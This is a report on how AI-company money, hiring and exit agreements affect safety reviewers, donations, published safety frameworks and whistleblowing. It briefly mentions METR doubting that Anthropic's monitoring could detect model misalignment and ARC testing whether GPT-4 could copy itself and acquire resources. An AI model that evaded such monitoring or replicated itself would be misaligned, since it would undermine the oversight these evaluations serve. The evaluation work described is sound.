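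METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they suspected that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

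In May 2026, METR published a review which found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

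These reviews count against the fourth step for METR. They do not show that refusing staff gifts made METR willing to criticise, because its researchers might have written the same reviews if it had accepted the money. A fair test would have a second group, funded by Anthropic or its staff, examine the same report. Something close to this may soon be possible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. But Accenture and METR differ in expertise as well as funding.

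### Access, friends and jobs

An evaluator can depend on an AI company for access even if it takes no money from the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. METR could not do this work if Anthropic withdrew that access.

The company also decides how much of the evidence METR can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

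*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

Future employment may tempt reviewers more than a donation does, because the money goes to the reviewer personally. One person who worked on METR's October assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, which METR disclosed. Bak-Coleman objects that the forum's checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company during the evaluation, so the answer was still "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

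Refusing donations from AI company staff may make this problem worse, because a reviewer then has less money to keep its own people from joining AI companies. METR's founder has written that hiring researchers is the main limit on its work, and that fundraising limits its hiring because AI companies pay so much.

### What drug trials suggest

Medical researchers have studied for decades whether funding changes findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons of drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer with studies paid for by others. The manufacturers' studies were 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would.

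Selection could explain some of that gap, because a manufacturer may pay to test only the drugs it already believes will work. Heres and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by looking at trials that compared one modern antipsychotic directly with another. About 90% of the company-funded trials favoured the funder's drug. Two drugs can't each be better than the other, but in some pairs each drug won when its own maker paid for the trial.

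A company that runs a drug trial can skew the evidence without inventing data, by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose, choosing which results to emphasise, or leaving the study unpublished. Turner and colleagues (2008) traced 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive.

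Unlike a drug company that funds a trial, an engineer who gives $50,000 to a nonprofit doesn't design its tests or own the results, and she can't stop it publishing. The evidence from medicine therefore only weakly supports the fear that staff gifts will soften nonprofits' judgements. It applies more directly to the AI companies themselves. Anthropic supplied the evidence for METR's reviews and could redact what METR wrote, so it had some of the control that a drug company has over a trial, even though it didn't pay METR. Its arrangement with Accenture is closer to that of a drug company funding a trial, because Anthropic also pays Accenture.

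AI reviews are also harder to check than drug trials. Regulators can demand a drug company's full data, and another laboratory can repeat the trial. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment without Anthropic's permission.

### Groups that donors leave out

Donors can change what the public hears about AI companies without changing any group's judgement. In a hypothetical field of ten safety groups with $2 million each, five work with AI companies and five campaign to stop them. If new donors give $20 million to the five that cooperate, those groups' share of the field's money rises from half to three-quarters. All ten groups are as honest as before, but the campaigners now have far fewer researchers and spokespeople than the others.

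Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and she thinks something like this is already happening. Transformer reported that she has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, also thinks it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI will see little money from sales of Anthropic stock. It expects the same for groups that oppose regulation, such as the Abundance Institute.

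Coefficient's statement to Transformer did not address Elmore's accusation. Coefficient said it increasingly works with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna and has raised more than $300 million from those other donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years. In an earlier post about AI safety, Coefficient admitted that it controlled a large share of the field's money and invited other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

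Elmore is right that Coefficient's staff have close ties to Anthropic, but their choices have an explanation that predates the company. In 2017, they already preferred working with a leading AI company to campaigning against one. Moskovitz and Tuna can also turn down grants for their own reasons. If Anthropic's interests explained Coefficient's choices, it should have become less willing to fund the industry's critics as its ties to the company grew. Someone could check this against its published grants.

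PauseAI US gets no money under either explanation, and new donors who follow Coefficient's advice probably won't fund it either. Donors who want a wider range of views in the field would have to look for groups that Coefficient has rejected.

### Giving before the money arrives

Anthropic's wealth began to affect donors outside the company before its staff could sell many shares. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who leads work on detecting new pathogens at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who share the staff's priorities should give sooner. He reasoned that a dollar is worth more to a charity now if the charity will receive far more money next year.

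Suppose a charity has $2 million this year and expects $20 million next year. A gift of $100,000 raises this year's budget by 5% but next year's by only 0.5%. If each equal percentage increase does the same amount of good, then:

value of an extra dollar ∝ 1 / budget

The gift does ten times as much good this year as it would next year. That advantage falls to about 1.8 times if there is an even chance that the new money doesn't come and next year's budget stays at $2 million. The average value of a dollar next year is then proportional to ½ × 1/20 + ½ × 1/2 = 0.275, compared with 1/2 this year.

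Kaufman's argument also depends on timing, and the lockups have delayed most of the money until 2027. A donor who gave away all her savings in December 2025 because she expected large donations from others in 2026 would have had little left to give in another year of scarce funding. The argument still holds for charities that can quickly use money to hire and train people, because a group with three staff cannot sensibly spend $20 million the following year.

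Charities and advisers have started to prepare for these gifts. In February 2026, Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised organisations to expect more attention from journalists if they received Anthropic money, and to invest in "high-integrity conduct" beforehand. Coefficient has divided its work into funds that outside donors can join, and seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services. These services make it easier for busy engineers to give, but may also lead many of them to fund the same groups.

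SecureBio has a financial interest in the coming gifts, and Anthropic uses it as an evaluator. An organisation in this position could spend the gifts on its pathogen work and not on its evaluations, but money for one part of a nonprofit often frees up money for another.

### Money for campaigns

Political gifts cost Anthropic's staff much more than charitable ones because they bring no tax deduction or company match. Staff also cannot use a donor-advised fund to give to a candidate.

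US law also limits what a person can give directly to a candidate for Congress. For the 2026 elections, the limit was $3,500 for the primary, in which a party's voters choose their candidate, and another $3,500 for the general election. Campaigners call these direct donations hard money. Groups that spend independently of the candidates, such as super PACs, can accept unlimited sums.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
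|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million in 2026 |
| Anthropic staff | Campaigns supporting four candidates | $401,250 by March 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 |

Public First Action is a bipartisan group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic had given it $20 million by March 2026 and, according to Canelakes, $40 million by November. The staff's gifts, which totalled about 1% of the company's $40 million, went to campaigns supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, the California state senator Scott Wiener, the Colorado state representative Manny Rutinel and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier AI.

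Small direct gifts can still matter. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes AI company employees who earn high hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, and forum threads where people urge them to support particular candidates. Candidates control these direct gifts, known as hard money, and pay lower rates for television advertising than outside groups do. A hundred engineers who each give a candidate the maximum for both the primary and general elections can provide $700,000, which is a lot of money in a primary.

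Leading the Future started in August 2025 and opposes what it considers excessive state regulation of AI. Its first backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The group reported raising $125 million in 2025 and chose Bores as its first target.

Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for a similar campaign for cryptocurrency companies in 2024, so it might well have funded one for AI whatever happened at OpenAI. Brockman was not known as a large political donor before 2025. OpenAI gave him a fortune and a strong interest in how the government regulates AI, so it probably had more influence on his political giving than on the other backers'.

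Both sides fund policies that could help their own businesses. Leading the Future's backers would save money if states passed fewer rules. Anthropic already pays for safety measures that some rivals skip, so a law requiring them would remove a disadvantage. In 2025 David Sacks, the former PayPal executive who became the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

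Not all of Anthropic's proposals favour stricter rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft bill that the company shared with Congress and that would have overridden many state AI laws. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. An employee who wants stricter rules may therefore donate to help elect a candidate, and Anthropic may later lobby that same politician for looser ones.

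### How the candidates fared

In an analysis after the November 2026 elections, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that the groups that favour AI safety had done well. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that month. A campaign group that had mostly backed Democrats would have a good record that year even if its advertisements had persuaded nobody. Groups on both sides also prefer candidates who are likely to win, since winners can vote on laws and may remember who helped them.

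Suppose a group backs 20 candidates. Without its help, 16 of them have a 95% chance of winning and four have an even chance, so about 17 would be expected to win anyway (16 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.5 = 17.2). If 18 win, the group can advertise a 90% success rate, although its money may have changed one result or none.

In a 1994 study of House of Representatives elections, the economist Steven Levitt tried to separate the effect of money from the quality of candidates. He looked at races in which the same two people faced each other more than once, so most of what voters liked or disliked about them stayed the same while their spending changed. He found that spending had a very small effect. Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and may never have heard of the candidates. AI donors supported several candidates in strongly Democratic districts, where the primary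 was the harder contest.

Campaign money can also influence politicians it doesn't target, in ways that election results don't show. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend heavily against Bores might drop an AI bill to avoid the same treatment, while one who saw Anthropic's money on the other side might keep the bill.

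## The spread of published safety frameworks between companies

The safety framework is the easiest to trace of the working practices that people may take to a new employer. It is a published policy in which an AI company says which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. No company had published one before September 2023. Twelve had by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

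METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) illustrates the idea with a company whose tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company would then need to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If it can't control users, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't keep out thieves, it should stop developing models with that ability until its security improves.

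| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic adopts its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, then called ARC Evals, publishes the general idea |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies describe their safety policies at the UK government's request, days before the Bletchley summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
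| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit; four more join later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish frameworks around the Paris summit |
| April 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its framework |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes its third version, and California passes a law requiring frameworks |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause on its own |
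| January 2027 | Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois |

At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

### What the companies copied

The first three frameworks follow the same plan but make different promises.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
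|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of danger | AI Safety Levels, based loosely on US biosafety levels | Scores from low to critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold rise in effective compute | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| If safeguards aren't ready | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | No release above a medium score, and no further development above a high one, counting safeguards | "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" |

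Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into one measure. It is unusual enough that three companies would be unlikely to choose it independently. The measure relies on research on scale that Kaplan and McCandlish led at OpenAI, but that research was public, so a company could use it without hiring either of them.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind cites the UK government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and thanks METR for its expertise. Google DeepMind clearly borrowed from the others, and it could have done so just by reading their documents.

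The companies' frameworks differ most in their commitments to stop. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause or delay whenever its safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind kept the option of continuing with extra precautions, such as more precise tests.

The companies also disagreed about what to do if a competitor was less careful. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that another company's dangerous model would not justify Anthropic releasing one too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. METR had suggested a stricter exception in 2023, under which a company could continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would also have to tell its staff, board and the authorities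 that its own work was no longer safe.

### What each explanation predicts

Former staff are one of several possible reasons why the frameworks resemble one another. Each explanation makes different predictions.

| Explanation | Order of adoption | Wording | Firms that hired nobody from earlier adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who changed employers | A firm adopts soon after hiring from an earlier adopter | Terms and procedures from the old employer | Late or missing frameworks |
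| Shared advisers | Firms that work with the adviser go first | The adviser's categories | They adopt if they take the same advice |
| Government requests | Frameworks cluster before summits | Headings from the request | They adopt along with everyone else |
| Competition for reputation | Close rivals follow one another quickly | Similar promises under new names | They adopt if customers or recruits care |
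| Law | Firms adopt or revise as the law takes effect | Terms from the law | They adopt if the law covers them |

### People who changed employers

Published safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, although staff mostly moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI well before either company had such a policy, and Aleksander Madry, who led the OpenAI team responsible for the Preparedness Framework, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone less prominent might have brought the idea from Anthropic, but the best-known moves do not explain why OpenAI adopted it.

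| Person | Moved from | Moved to | Policy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | Alignment Research Center (ARC), then the US AI Safety Institute | Designed much of the original idea while at ARC |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | ARC Evals, now METR | Led the group that published the idea and advised Anthropic |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, 2025 | Helped METR present the idea in 2023, then led Anthropic's 2026 revision |
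| Allan Dafoe | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Google DeepMind | Helped lead the work on its 2024 framework |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Safety Institute | Co-wrote proposals for safety standards in 2023 while at OpenAI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic | Led alignment research at OpenAI; joined Anthropic after it had a framework |

Former OpenAI staff influenced safety frameworks more from outside the industry. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. He founded ARC after leaving. ARC's evaluations team (ARC Evals), led by Barnes, later became METR. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it.

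Christiano and Barnes both worked at OpenAI, but they may not have got the idea for safety frameworks there. While at OpenAI, Christiano was also advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk, and he would probably have kept working on the problem at another employer. He may have learned at OpenAI what an AI company would accept. Nobody has published the early drafts, which might show where each clause came from.

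Karnofsky is the clearest case of someone bringing experience with safety frameworks into a company. But Anthropic had adopted the first version of its framework more than a year before he joined, so he changed an existing practice rather than introducing it.

Many of these people were already working together before the first framework appeared. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, and use the results to decide whether to release it. Anderljung was then at GovAI, which Dafoe had founded, Barnhart was at Google DeepMind, and their co-authors Leung and Cullen O'Keefe were at OpenAI. Google DeepMind later thanked Barnhart for contributing to its framework. People at rival companies could therefore develop similar policies without anyone changing jobs.

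Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI after it had published its framework, but neither of their new companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, was among the twelve that METR listed in December 2025. This is only weak evidence against the idea that departing staff reliably take the practice of publishing a framework with them, because neither company had released a large model by then.

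### Advisers, summits and reputation

METR's advice explains the early frameworks better than hiring does. METR worked closely with Anthropic, and Google DeepMind thanked it by name. OpenAI had given ARC early access to GPT-4 so it could test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In September 2023, METR thought more than one developer could realistically have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and OpenAI published its framework that December.

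OpenAI might have written a similar framework without METR or Anthropic. It already had a joint safety board with Microsoft that had reviewed GPT-4 and had to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board had some features of a responsible scaling policy, though it did not decide whether to train a model. OpenAI also announced its Preparedness team and planned framework only five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, so it may well have started planning before then.

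Government requests best explain when companies published their safety frameworks. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reports that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all responded to a request the technology secretary made the month before. The government asked about nine safety areas, including "responsible capability scaling", its name for METR's idea.

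Not every company wrote a framework when asked. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence graded the companies' replies and found that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy by then. The centre gave Anthropic 82% overall and Amazon 58%. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did not publish frameworks until February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline.

Summit dates clearly mattered. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs, and xAI published a draft, in the week before the Paris summit or on its opening day. At least five of the twelve companies published a framework or draft in the ten days up to one of the three summits, though those days make up less than 4% of the period from September 2023 to December 2025. It is hard to believe that companies that had waited more than a year would have published anyway,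 though a deadline may only have hurried the others.

Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi also published frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments. Both are far from the job market that connects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Only six companies' frameworks, including G42's, contain all nine elements that METR looks for. This suggests that a company can produce a full framework without hiring from the early adopters, although nobody has published a complete employment history of the people who wrote G42's.

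Competition for reputation probably also encouraged companies to adopt frameworks. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped to start a "race to the top" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. However, Anthropic benefits from presenting itself as the leader, and Google DeepMind took eight months. OpenAI's choice of the name "Preparedness Framework" fits the idea of rivalry, since it avoided a competitor's label. OpenAI gave a sensible technical reason for the name, which was that models can become much more capable without growing in scale.

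Companies that care mainly about appearances are likely to copy the easy parts of a framework more often than the demanding ones. METR's comparison gives some support for this. All twelve frameworks describe how the company will oversee and update its policy, but only nine include conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. However, companies may instead leave out conditions for halting development because they don't build the most capable models.

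### Research on shared practices

Researchers have studied how AI companies influence scientific habits, which are easier to measure than safety norms. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined roughly 9,000 AI papers whose authors had released their code. About 80% came from universities and other public bodies, 5% from companies and 15% from mixed teams. The study compared the three groups' research topics, publication venues and ways of writing and sharing code.

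To measure the variety of topics, Houssard used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a group's work on topic i. With base-2 logarithms, a group that divides its work evenly among four topics scores 2, while a group that devotes 97% to one topic and 1% to each of the other three scores 0.24. Houssard adjusted for differences in group size by repeatedly drawing equal-sized samples from each group. Academic research was more varied, and mixed teams chose topics much as company teams did.

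| | Academic teams | Mixed teams | Company teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that went on to full publication | 23.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| Average wait for publication | About 1 year | About 1.2 years | About 1.3 years |

The publication rate of mixed teams was almost halfway between those of company-only and academic-only teams. The differences in waiting times among the three groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. Academics who worked without company colleagues had not adopted companies' habits, so any convergence seems to happen through direct collaboration.

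Selection could produce the same result, because academics who already like industrial research may be more willing to work with companies. Houssard compared different teams rather than following the same researchers before and after they began collaborating. To study safety policy in this before-and-after way, researchers could compare a company's drafts from before and after it hired someone from a rival. Personal contact might matter less for safety policy, since a policy team can read a competitor's framework in an afternoon but can't learn research habits so easily.

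### Weaker promises and missing frameworks

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection and Mistral both had founders from Google DeepMind, but those founders left before Google DeepMind wrote its framework, so the two companies are only limited evidence against the idea that staff take the practice with them to new companies.

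Early adopters kept their commitment to publish safety frameworks longer than their commitment to stop development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, calls the greater attention to misalignment an improvement. But it finds that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which makes OpenAI's promise hard to enforce.

Anthropic's change was larger. Under the original policy, it would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made the strictest measures recommendations for the industry. It also began to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

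Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping its promise. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had become less interested in safety rules, and no single company could carry out some of the security measures that Anthropic's higher levels seemed to require. These are serious problems, and METR had warned in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough. But a company is only weakly bound by a promise it can drop when keeping it becomes too difficult, and the original promise had helped Anthropic's reputation for more than two years.

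The frameworks still affect how companies behave. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without a published threshold, OpenAI would have had less reason to make such an awkward announcement.

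Publishing a framework has therefore become a norm among the leading American companies, and their competitors and critics now expect it, but there is no such norm of pausing unilaterally when safeguards fall behind.

### When the law requires a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must describe how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they can choose their own thresholds. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days.

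New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

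None of these laws can explain the first frameworks, because all twelve companies on METR's list published theirs before SB 53 took effect. The law's influence is clearer in later documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI (OpenAI, 2026). It covers the four risks the European code singles out: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI planned in 2023 to track persuasion, but persuasion was not one of the three categories in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. Manipulation probably reappeared in the 2026 document because of the European code.

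The voluntary frameworks also influenced the laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Legislators could see that several companies already published such documents, which made it harder for the industry to argue that requiring them was unworkable. Without the early frameworks, states might still have regulated AI after some public incident, but probably later or in a different form.

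Former staff such as Christiano and Barnes deserve some credit for the laws, because they helped develop the practice that legislators adopted. OpenAI, their former employer, deserves less, because it is unclear how much of the idea came from their work there. Former staff should not get credit each time a company publishes a framework from now on. If a large developer in California hires a safety researcher from Anthropic in 2027 and then publishes a framework, the law is enough to explain it. Evidence of the researcher's influence would have to be something the law does not require, such as a stricter threshold or a promise to stop.

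## Exit agreements and public warnings by departing staff

Outsiders can read an AI company's safety framework, but they depend largely on its staff to learn whether the company follows it. Staff who leave may keep quiet for fear of losing their shares, or may feel free to speak because those shares have made them financially secure.

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, resigns on her third anniversary with 30,000 vested shares worth $1.5 million and few other savings. She wants to criticise her employer in public, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would respond by cancelling her shares. On average, speaking out would cost her $150,000:

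expected loss = chance of losing the shares × value of the shares she still holds

If she sells 10,000 shares in a tender offer first, her expected loss falls to $100,000. She also has $500,000 in cash that the company can't take back, so she has less to fear from annoying future employers. She would still lose money if her criticism lowered the price of her remaining shares, even if the company had no power over them.

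### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed that the agreement lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares.

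Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI offered departing staff only the shares they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox this was "egregious and unusual".

Vox obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their shares. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and when employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, the company's representatives warned them that not signing could affect their equity. After one man did get legal advice, OpenAI threatened to bar him from future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his shares but had almost no way to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

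Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle very advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement. The New York Times later put his vested shares at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion at the time. At the company's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same holding could be worth more than $20 million, so a similar threat to a departing employee's vested shares would now put far more money at stake.

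Piper's first report appeared on 17 May, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Sam Altman apologised the next day and said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found Kwon's signature on a letter containing the 60-day rule. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity, and those documents let OpenAI cancel a dismissed employee's shares or exclude anyone from a tender offer.

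On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing former staff from it, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June CNBC reported that in some past share sales OpenAI had let former staff sell at most $2 million, compared with $10 million for current staff. The company then promised to treat both groups alike.

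### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal. Deadline reported 13 signatories, some of them anonymous.

| Employer when signing, or last AI employer | Former staff, named | Former staff, anonymous | Current staff, named | Current staff, anonymous |
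|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody working at OpenAI at the time signed by name. Neel Nanda, who signed by name while working at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, said he had no particular complaint about either company. The signatories made four requests, and California's SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, later partly met the first two.

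| Request to AI companies | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and no threats to vested shares | Bans contracts that stop certain staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to officials or managers |
| A verifiably anonymous way to warn the board, regulators and independent experts | Requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel |
| A culture in which staff can discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets | Nothing |
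| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Nothing |

SB 53's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or is breaking the law. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. An employee punished for reporting can sue. If she shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

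Most engineers at an AI company fall outside that definition, but an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the older law probably now covers an engineer who reports that her company skipped a test promised in its framework. Neither law protects someone just for giving a newspaper interview.

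### A complaint, a court brief and new policies

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

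In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that OpenAI would betray its mission if its nonprofit lost control of the business. Four of them, including Kokotajlo, had also signed the Right to Warn letter. A month later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware probably influenced this decision more than the brief did, because they had been negotiating with OpenAI and could have challenged the restructuring in court. The former staff may have helped by giving the attorneys general evidence of what OpenAI had promised when it recruited people.

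Anthropic changed its agreements soon after OpenAI did. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, though the company had never linked them to vested shares. Anthropic had started removing the terms on 1 June, two weeks after Piper's first report. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that OpenAI did so after the press exposed its exit agreements.

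### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also believed that private companies should not decide alone whether to build AI far more capable than people.

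Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised in his posts. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but feared that it would.

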